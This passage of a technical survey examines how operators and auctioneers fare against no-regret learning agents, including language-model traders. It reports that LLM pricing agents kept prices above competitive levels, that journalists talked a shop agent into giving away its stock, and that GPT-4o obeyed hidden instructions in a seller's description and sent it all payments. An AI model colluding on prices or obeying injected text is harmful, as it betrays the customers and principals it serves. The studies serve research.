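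*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) extended this to games with several moves, in which the operator sees only the outcome of each round, answering a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open. To measure how far an action falls short of the learner's best one, the operator tests two payments for it, each under a new signal. If the learner takes the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, the payment is roughly enough to cover the shortfall. If it does so in at most a quarter, the payment is too small or barely enough. A payment very close to the shortfall may give no clear answer, but at least one of the two always does, so each pair of tests narrows the range in which the shortfall can lie. Play approaches the operator's best equilibrium at a rate of about $T^{-1/4}$, while average payments fall at about $T^{-1/8}$.

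The rounds and payments needed for learning limit both methods to small games. Five sellers with ten prices each have 100,000 joint actions, and the operator has to learn every seller's payoffs at all of them. For estimating payoffs to within 0.01, Yorulmaz and Başar's bound for one-shot games is on the order of $10^{11}$ rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the total payment needed for learning grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

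### What the guarantee depends on

Of the assumptions, the regret bound is the one where an error does the least harm. If the learners' regret is four times what the operator expected, the bound on the average payment in a one-shot game rises from $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to $5\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A bonus set for the actual regret would have given $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the mistake makes the bound only a quarter larger.

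The kind of regret the learners keep low matters more. As with the private hints about the bonus, a learner must evaluate its play separately for each message, or at least compare it with always obeying the messages. It must also count the payments as part of its reward. For example, a seller's pricing program will not respond to a rebate that reaches the seller's bank account but is missing from the program's records.

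The channels must also stay private. If both learners in the matching game saw the whole draw, the operator would have to pay each of them 1 to stay at (T, R), an outcome worth only 1 to the operator.

Finally, learners' owners could use side payments to profit from the operator's compensation. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the owners of learning agents can reward one another's agents for particular actions. In the matching game with a bonus, learner 2 is indifferent between L and R after hearing "R", apart from the bonus $\alpha$. Learner 1's owner could therefore offer it slightly more than $\alpha$ to play L in every round. The operator owes learner 1 a compensation of 2 whenever learner 2 disobeys and learner 1 does not. That would happen in two thirds of all rounds, so the operator would pay about 1.33 per round while the arrangement lasted. An operator that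 promises such compensation needs to rule out side payments, or to stop paying once disobedience exceeds what the learners' regret can explain.

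## A seller facing several learning bidders

Repeated auctions are the best-studied case of one operator facing many learners. The seller is the operator and commits to an auction rule, and the bidders are programs that learn what to bid. The seller usually doesn't know what the item is worth to each bidder. It may commit to one rule for every round or to a schedule of rules that change over time.

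*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit a single mean-based buyer by changing prices over time. Suppose the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. No fixed price earns the seller more than 1/4 per round. Now suppose a high bid wins the item for free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. For each value, the buyer keeps a separate running total of what the high bid would have earned. At a value of 1/2, this total stays positive until the last round, so the buyer keeps paying 1. At a value of 1/4, the buyer stops bidding high only after two thirds of the game. The seller averages 1/3 per round. With more bids and careful timing, the seller can get arbitrarily close to 1/2, the buyer's average value. No seller can do better against a no-regret buyer, because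 the buyer could always have bid zero.

### Taking nearly the whole surplus

With several bidders, the seller also has to find out who values the item most. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this while charging the winners their full value. Every bidder draws a new value each round from the same distribution, and the seller divides the game into phases. In the first half of each phase, the seller runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the second half, the seller adds a surcharge of twice the difference between those two bids.

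Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal chance. A winner with a value of 0.75 pays the following prices:

| Rival's value | Price in the first half | Price in the second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The bidder gains in the first half and loses the same amount in the second. It keeps bidding through the expensive second half because the bid's total payoff so far is still higher than that of the other bids.

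This cannot go on forever, because a bidder with a value of 0.75 would have profited over the whole phase from the bid that stands for 0.5, and by the end of the phase that lower bid's total has caught up. The seller then starts a new phase in which the label that stood for 0.5 stands for 0.75 and the other labels move up in the same way. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* shows that finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is intractable in general games, but here the seller can write down a nearly optimal one.

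The bidders could in principle settle into a joint pattern that spoils the seller's plan. Cai and colleagues rule this out with an argument that starts from the highest value. In the first half of a phase, the intended bid is at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do. Once bidders with a value of 1 have learned to use it, a bidder with a value of 0.75 that bids too high sometimes wins at a price of 1, so it learns to stop. Bidders with a value of 0.5 then learn the same way, and so on down. The argument relies on bidders drawing new values every round, so that each regularly meets rivals with every value.

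In the example, the higher of the two values averages 0.78. With truthful bidders, a second-price auction would earn the seller 0.47 per round, or 0.58 with the best reserve price (a minimum price for the item). Cai and colleagues' seller loses revenue only in a few set-up phases at the start, so with 100 phases it averages at least 0.75 in the long run.

Cai and colleagues call their auction "fairly impractical", and bidders have two defences against it. The first is a better learning rule. In the single-buyer example, the buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better by acting as it did with a value of 1/4, when it stopped buying earlier. Braverman and colleagues construct a rule that gives a buyer low regret for not acting as it would with a lower value. If every bidder uses this rule, the seller can do no better than to run Myerson's auction in every round. Among auctions in which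 bidding one's true value is always optimal, Myerson's earns the most from bidders who reason perfectly. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) calls learning rules that limit the seller in this way "strategically robust".

### Bidders that never overbid

The other defence is never to bid more than the item is worth. Even then, the seller in the single-buyer example can get more than 1/4. It accepts bids of 1/2 throughout the game and bids of 1/4 only after the first third, and the winner pays its bid. At a value of 1/2, the buyer switches to the lower bid as soon as it can win. At a value of 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2, because the lower bid's total profit catches up only at the end. The seller averages 7/24, about 0.29.

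Braverman and colleagues prove that, against one such buyer, the seller does best by charging winners their bids and lowering the minimum bid over time. The revenue is given by a linear program whose unknowns are how often the buyer wins and how much it gains at each value. This seller can earn much more than one who sets a fixed price. For one family of distributions with highest value $H$, the best fixed price earns 1, while this seller earns an amount of order $\ln \ln H$. The buyer's average value is $\ln H$, so the buyer still saves a great deal by not overbidding.

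Cai and colleagues show that much of this method fails with several bidders, because a bid's payoff then depends on what the other bidders have learned. The natural extensions of the linear program still give an upper bound on revenue, but they allow combinations of winning chances and gains that no auction can produce. A linear program can find the best auction with a falling minimum bid, but such an auction is not always optimal.

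Cai and colleagues also consider a fuller description of the outcome, which adds how often a bid equal to the bidder's value would have won. If the allowed bids are exactly the possible values, the average of two achievable outcomes may not be achievable, so no linear program in these quantities can describe exactly what the seller can achieve.

### A second-price auction left to run

A seller can also run the same standard auction in every round, and revenue then depends on how the bidders learn. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this case with two bidders whose values never change. The bidders use exponential weights and cannot bid above their values.

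Suppose the item is worth 1 to the high bidder and 0.5 to the low bidder. In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better. The textbook prediction is therefore that the high bidder wins and pays 0.5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the high bidder wins almost every round but pays only about 0.27 on average.

The low bidder stops learning too early. At first both bidders try all their bids, and the low bidder bids 0.5 often enough that the high bidder learns any lower bid may lose. The high bidder soon bids above 0.5 in every round. From then on, all of the low bidder's bids lose and earn 0, so their relative weights stop changing. The low bidder slightly favours higher bids by then but still uses the whole range from 0 to 0.5. The high bidder pays whatever the low bidder bids, and has no reason to change because every bid above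 0.5 wins at the same price.

Neither bidder has any regret in the long run, and the seller could do worse still:

| What the bidders do | Seller's average |
|---|---|
| Both bid their values | 0.50 |
| Both learn with exponential weights | 0.27 |
| High bidder always bids 1, low bidder always bids 0 | 0 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium, so the auction's guaranteed revenue is 0 even if the bidders have no internal regret. A reserve price raises this guarantee, since the high bidder will learn to pay any reserve clearly below its value. But a seller that does not know the values must either set a low reserve or risk not selling.

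The low price also gives the bidders' owners a reason to misreport their values to their own programs. Suppose the item is worth 0.4 to one owner and 0.5 to the other. If the first owner enters a value of 1, it wins nearly every round at about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 per win. Kolumbus and Nisan find a larger effect in an auction of two advertising slots where winners pay their bids. With truthful reports, the seller gets 31% of the total value, close to the 33% it would get in Nash equilibrium. When the owners choose their reports strategically, the seller's share falls to 11%.

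### Why paying one's own bid helps the seller

First-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, have no comparable dominant strategy. Yet they give the seller a better guarantee against learners with no internal regret. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, consider bids in steps of $1/k$ between 0 and 1. If the bidders' average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$, the seller's average revenue is at least

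$$v_2 - \frac{3}{k} - O(\varepsilon k^2),$$

where $v_2$ is the second-highest value. A low price cannot last here because the winner would have to bid low itself, and the runner-up could then profit by bidding slightly more. In the second-price auction, the winner can bid high and still pay a low price.

Ipsen and Skoulakis prove the bound with linear-programming duality, as in the earlier calculation of how much the operator can lose from the learners' regret. Against a standard swap-regret rule, at most order $k^5/\delta^2$ rounds are needed to bring the last term down to order $\delta$. If $k = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about $10^{12}$ rounds, ignoring constants, or about 32 years at one auction per millisecond. With $k = 20$ and the same $\delta$, the time falls to less than four days, but the $3/k$ term rises from 0.03 to 0.15. In their experiments, revenue converges faster than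 the bound guarantees.

The guarantee fails if the bidders' external regret is the only kind that vanishes. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which the item is worth 1 to both bidders, who always bid the same amount and cycle through 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each bidder wins half the time and earns 0.271 per round on average. The best fixed bid, 0.47, would have earned 0.265, so neither has external regret. The seller earns an average of 0.46 per round instead of nearly 1.

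Mean-based bidders do not settle into this pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based bidders' long-run bid frequencies converge, the price approaches the lower of their two values.

### Making truthful bids strictly better

The auction examples show that dominant strategies do not by themselves rule out bad joint patterns. Bidding one's value is only weakly dominant in the second-price auction, so the low bidder can underbid forever without reducing its payoff. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same problem arises in a broad class of deterministic truthful auctions. When bidders use exponential weights, the runner-up keeps underbidding if the winner learns at least as fast. In many such auctions, including the second-price auction, the runner-up learns to bid its value if it learns sufficiently faster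 than the winner.

Bidders also learn to bid truthfully when they draw new values every round, according to earlier work cited by Aggarwal and colleagues, because every bidder then has a chance of winning. For fixed values, Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based bidders learn to bid their values in any auction where truthful bidding is strictly best against all rival bids. The seller can therefore supply the randomness by mixing a small amount of such an auction into a second-price auction, which restores the textbook revenue in the long run. A reserve price alone does not achieve this when the seller knows only the distribution of values.

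The seller can make truthful bidding strictly best by picking a bidder at random and offering it the item at a random price between 0 and 1, selling if its bid is at least that price. With two bidders, underbidding by $x$ then costs a bidder $x^2/4$ per round on average.

Suppose the seller in the example does this for 10 million rounds and then runs a second-price auction for another 90 million. If the bidders use exponential weights with a learning rate of 1/10,000, the low bidder ends up bidding about 0.46 on average. The seller averages roughly 0.44 over the whole game, including the cost of the first stage. Small mistakes disappear most slowly because they cost the bidder little.

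Aggarwal and colleagues also compare the seller's total revenue with what truthful bidders would have paid in a second-price auction. If the seller must use the same truthful auction throughout, its worst-case shortfall grows at least as fast as $T^{3/4}$. Switching auctions once, at a time fixed in advance, reduces this to about $\sqrt{T}$.

### Regret in real advertising auctions

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) used a week of search advertising data from Bing to study whether real bidders have low regret. They chose nine accounts from one industry that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used algorithms. The data do not include what a click was worth to the advertiser, so for each listing (an ad with its own bid) they inferred the value at which the bidding performed best relative to the best fixed bid.

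In about 30% of listings, the advertiser did at least as well, or almost as well, as the best fixed bid. In the rest, the shortfall was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid in these listings. The advertisers' bids averaged about 60% of their estimated values.

Braverman and colleagues cite this study as evidence that bidding on Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning. This reading is generous because most listings had a substantial shortfall even at the most favourable value. Regret of this size would also make some of the revenue guarantees useless. Ipsen and Skoulakis's bound multiplies average regret by $k^2$, so with $k = 20$, an average regret of 0.01 produces an error term of about 4, ignoring constants, while revenue cannot exceed 1.

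The study also compared the bidding only with fixed bids, so it does not show whether the advertisers had low internal regret, which the first-price guarantee requires. Its data come from a version of the second-price auction, but several major ad exchanges have switched to first-price auctions, including Google Ad Manager, Google AdSense, Yahoo Advertising and Xandr (*Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions*, 2025).

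## Whether deployed trading and negotiating agents fit the assumptions

The advertisers in the Bing study probably used fairly simple bidding programs, whereas many newer trading and negotiating agents run on language models. An operator facing such agents can rely on the commitment theorems only if the agents' average regret vanishes over many rounds of a game with fixed payoffs. For the correlated Stackelberg value, their average internal regret has to vanish. The operator must also keep its commitment in every round and know the agents' payoffs well enough to choose a good commitment.

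The operator's guarantee requires less than a no-regret rule, which must keep regret low against every possible opponent. D'Andrea's proof uses only the regret that the learners build up against the fixed mixture and each other, so an agent that a hostile opponent could exploit may still be good enough. The upper limit on what the operator can earn requires agents that keep their regret low even when the operator is trying to exploit them.

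### Regret of language-model agents

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured regret directly, mostly for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, the researchers showed the model how each of its actions would have done in every earlier round and asked it to assign a probability to each action for the next round. The prompts did not mention regret or explain how to use the history.

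Park and colleagues tested the models on six standard two-player games, 20 times each, and on 100 random games with three or four players. In most of these games the models' average regret fell over time, and it was often lower than that of two standard no-regret rules. They measured only external regret, but each player in the six standard games has just two actions, so low external regret in those games also means low internal regret.

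In the experiment most like a fixed commitment, GPT-4o chose between two actions for 500 rounds with no other players. The actions' losses came from a fixed distribution, as they would for a single learner facing an operator that never changes its mixed strategy. To keep the prompt short, it included only running totals. GPT-4o's regret grew roughly like $T^{0.85}$, compared with about $T^{0.6}$ for exponential weights.

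If regret grows like $T^{0.85}$, average regret per round still vanishes, but very slowly. With one learner, the operator's shortfall per round is proportional to $\sqrt{R(T)/T}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and about 10,000 times as many if it grows like $T^{0.85}$. An exponent fitted to 500 rounds is only a rough guide to behavior over a million, but this one gives an operator little reason to expect quick results.

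#### Where regret did not vanish

In two other tests, Park and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In one, the better action alternated from round to round, and the costs included random noise. GPT-4 had done well on a similar sequence without the noise, because it recognized the pattern.

In the other, an adversary waited for GPT-4's probabilities and then assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. The two losses sum to 10 in every round, so one of the actions has an average loss of at most 5. A model that always puts 70% on the action it favours loses 7 per round on average, so its regret is at least 2 per round however long the game lasts. It can avoid regret only by staying close to even odds. An operator that keeps to a fixed mixture would never behave like this adversary, so the result casts more doubt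 on the ceiling than on the guarantee.

Regret also depends on how the agent receives its history. In a further test, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. With the full record, GPT-4 did better than any single action would have. With only the totals, which hide the alternation, it had much more regret than the standard rules. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) examines the same issue in repeated routing games between identical agents, varying whether they see other agents' past actions and whether they see payoffs or regret. The cost of supplying the full record grows with the square of the number of rounds, so a developer might change an agent's memory format to save money. This could change the agent's regret even if the model stays the same.

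GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and work on newer models has often addressed questions other than whether regret vanishes. For example, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games and tests whether play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Developers could also train agents to have low regret. Park and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, this way, and the trained models kept their regret low in both of the tests that GPT-4 failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret, the kind an operator would prefer its learners to keep low, but a model with one layer of attention is far simpler than any commercial agent.

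### Agents that learn elsewhere or not at all

GPT-4's parameters stayed fixed in these tests, so it learned only within the conversation, from the information about the game in its prompt. Many trading and negotiating agents learn in some other way, or don't learn at all.

Some deployed agents improve only when their developers retrain them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between nine kinds of software negotiator, including one trained by reinforcement learning on isolated negotiations. That agent completed far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. Training the same design against rivals prevented this drop, but that version failed because its inputs in deployment had different values than in training. Until someone retrains such an agent, it can repeat the same mistake in every round, and its regret then grows in proportion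 to the number of rounds.

Sometimes the learner is the agent's owner. In the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), agents held about 120,000 negotiations while the participants refined their prompts. An owner who keeps revising a prompt may well behave like a learner with low regret. But each revision then counts as one round, and there were presumably far fewer revisions than negotiations.

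#### A simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which up to 100 customer agents bought from 300 business agents. Each customer wanted particular dishes or services and amenities such as parking. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an offer. With a good search tool, the best models came close to the highest total value customers could have obtained.

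Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues note that these markets were static, with no learning from past outcomes. If a customer's agent kept taking the first offer over many purchases, its regret would keep growing unless the business that responded fastest also offered good value. The marketplace's owner might then gain more by controlling the order in which offers arrive than by committing to a schedule of fees. The commitment theorems cannot be used to estimate that gain, because they assume no-regret learners, which are affected by order only through their payoffs.

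#### Markets with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Each employee had a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

That is about five deals per person, for items such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents had no repeated game with stable payoffs in which to reduce their regret. Anthropic ran three more versions of the market alongside the real one for comparison, but these were independent copies and gave the agents no extra practice.

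Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books for employees in six offices. The company later re-ran each trading floor dozens of times to compare models and instructions. Here too, the additional runs make the comparison more reliable but don't give any agent more time to learn.

### Prices above the competitive level

Repeated pricing comes much closer to the theory. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could communicate only through their prices.

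Fish and colleagues first ran the experiment with GPT-4 and repeated it in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. Over the last 50 periods, GPT-5.2's average price was 1.79 and its median price was 1.72. The one-period Nash price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

Under the paper's demand formula, each firm earns about 30.9 per period if both always charge 1.72. A firm that charged 1.58 while its rival stayed at 1.72 would earn about 33.0. Each firm therefore has a regret of about 2 per period for as long as the high prices last.

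One explanation is that the agents had too little time. For an agent choosing among ten prices, Hartline's regret bound for exponential weights stays above 2 per period until about period 7,000. Even a rule with a proven guarantee could have had as much regret as these agents after 300 periods.

But the agents also behaved as if they expected retaliation. When one cut its price, the other tended to respond with lower prices for several periods. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

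Regret compares payoffs while holding the rival's prices fixed, so it ignores any price war that a cut would have caused. A far-sighted agent might accept some regret in every round to avoid a price war, and if so, more time may not remove that regret. For the same reason, convergence to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would not reassure an operator. Such equilibria can rest on threats, and they can leave the operator with less than its correlated Stackelberg value, which is defined for the single-round game.

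The agents were not consistently far-sighted. In another version of the GPT-4 experiment, the agents had instructions to prefer earlier profits to later ones. This should have made the threat of a price war less effective, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

#### What coordination costs an operator

In the earlier example of a marketplace owner with two sellers that choose quantities, a fee of 1/2 per unit earned the owner 1/6 per round if the sellers had no internal regret. If the sellers instead cut their total sales from 1/3 to 1/4, which maximizes their joint profit, the owner's income falls by a quarter, to 1/8, even though each seller's regret is only about 0.004 per round. No other fee would earn the owner more if the sellers kept maximizing their joint profit.

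Other simulated agents have coordinated in different ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that sold several products divided the market between them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated financial traders that had private information and used reinforcement learning. The traders sustained profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

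Knowledge at Wharton summarizes the two mechanisms. In the first, a change in the market price triggers punishment for a trader that departs from the pattern, much like a price war. In the second, the algorithms share the same learning biases, so they make the same mistakes without any threat. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion when there is no secret agreement. The objection to the term is fair and may matter in court, but the term doesn't change how much an operator loses.

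#### Whether agents built on the same model act alike

Given the second mechanism, agents with a common design may coordinate more easily, but sharing a model does not make them act identically. Fish and colleagues note that copies of the same model with the same instructions typically behave differently from each other and from one run to the next, because their output is partly random.

Agents can also keep prices high when their instructions differ. In one experiment, one GPT-4 agent was told that lower prices usually lead to more sales, while its rival was only reminded to focus on profit. Both charged more than the competitive price, but the first agent charged less than the second and earned more. Later work by the same group found that Claude and Gemini models also tended to set high prices, to varying degrees.

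All this evidence of coordination comes from simulations. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This result does not show that the firms' agents coordinated, since better pricing by each firm alone could have the same effect.

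### What the operator has to supply

The studies differ in who could have made a commitment and in what the agents could all observe:

| Setting | Type of evidence | Who could commit | What agents could observe in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues | Simulation | The marketplace owner, through search and message rules | Businesses' descriptions |
| Project Deal, Anthropic | Trade in real goods, plus three unexecuted copies | The organizer, through the market's rules | Posts in a common channel |
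| Pricing, Fish and colleagues | Simulation | A platform that charged the firms fees, though the experiment had none | Both firms' past prices |
| Trading, Dou and colleagues | Simulation | A trading venue, through its fees and rules | Market prices |

None of these settings had an operator that recommended actions to the agents. The shared history may still help them coordinate, as it does for the learners in D'Andrea's games. Agents that can also talk to each other may coordinate more. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded through other channels of communication.

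#### Keeping the commitment

The learners don't have to believe the operator's announcement, because they respond to their past payoffs. But the operator has to keep to its mixture in every round. Ordinary software can do this easily, but a language model may not. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. An operator that wants a language model to talk to customers should therefore let separate code set the prices and make the random draws.

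Telling an agent to bargain hard is not a commitment either. Some participants in Project Deal did this, and their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from higher asking prices. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on selling prices. Buyers who gave this instruction did not pay less.

#### Knowing the payoffs

An operator can misjudge an agent's payoffs even if it knows exactly what the agent's owner wants. In Project Swap, each agent learned about its owner's taste in books from a chat of about five minutes. Anthropic found that the agent's ranking of the books agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The commitment theorems require the payoffs that the agent acts on, and these may differ from the customer preferences that a marketplace would learn from a survey.

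The operator may also not know which model it faces. In Project Deal, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some participants and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. So owners with identical preferences can have agents that respond differently to the same offer.

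Some agents respond to text that should not affect their payoffs. When a business in Bansal and colleagues' marketplace hid false instructions in its description, GPT-4o often sent it all the payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have tested the commitment guarantee with language-model agents. Such a test would fix an operator's mixed strategy, let several agents adapt to it, and compare the operator's average payoff with the correlated Stackelberg value. Many negotiation studies have no operator. For example, the Yale analysis described in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) examines which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain.

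The closest experiment is an auction in Fish and colleagues' paper. The seller ran the same first-price auction for 300 rounds with two GPT-4 bidders, both of which valued the item at $v$. In equilibrium, each would bid $v$ or a cent less. Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 12 runs each:

| What the prompt emphasized | Each bidder's average profit | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|
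| Lower bids mean lower payments | $0.115v$ | $0.77v$ |
| Higher bids win more often | $0.006v$ | $0.99v$ |

Both statements are true and neither changes the bidders' payoffs, but the choice between them cost the seller more than a fifth of its revenue. If both bidders had always bid $0.77v$, either could have nearly doubled its profit by bidding slightly more. The low revenue therefore does not contradict Ipsen and Skoulakis's guarantee, which applies only when swap regret is close to zero. But the seller had no control over the bidders' prompts and could not have known from its own rules which revenue to expect.

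The game with the bonus would be a simple, direct test. If the operator pays the bonus in 40% of rounds, the theory predicts that it will earn at least 0.76 per round in the long run. An experimenter could record each agent's internal regret along with the operator's payoff. If the payoff stayed below 0.76, the experimenter could use the duality weights to calculate how much of the shortfall came from each agent's regret.
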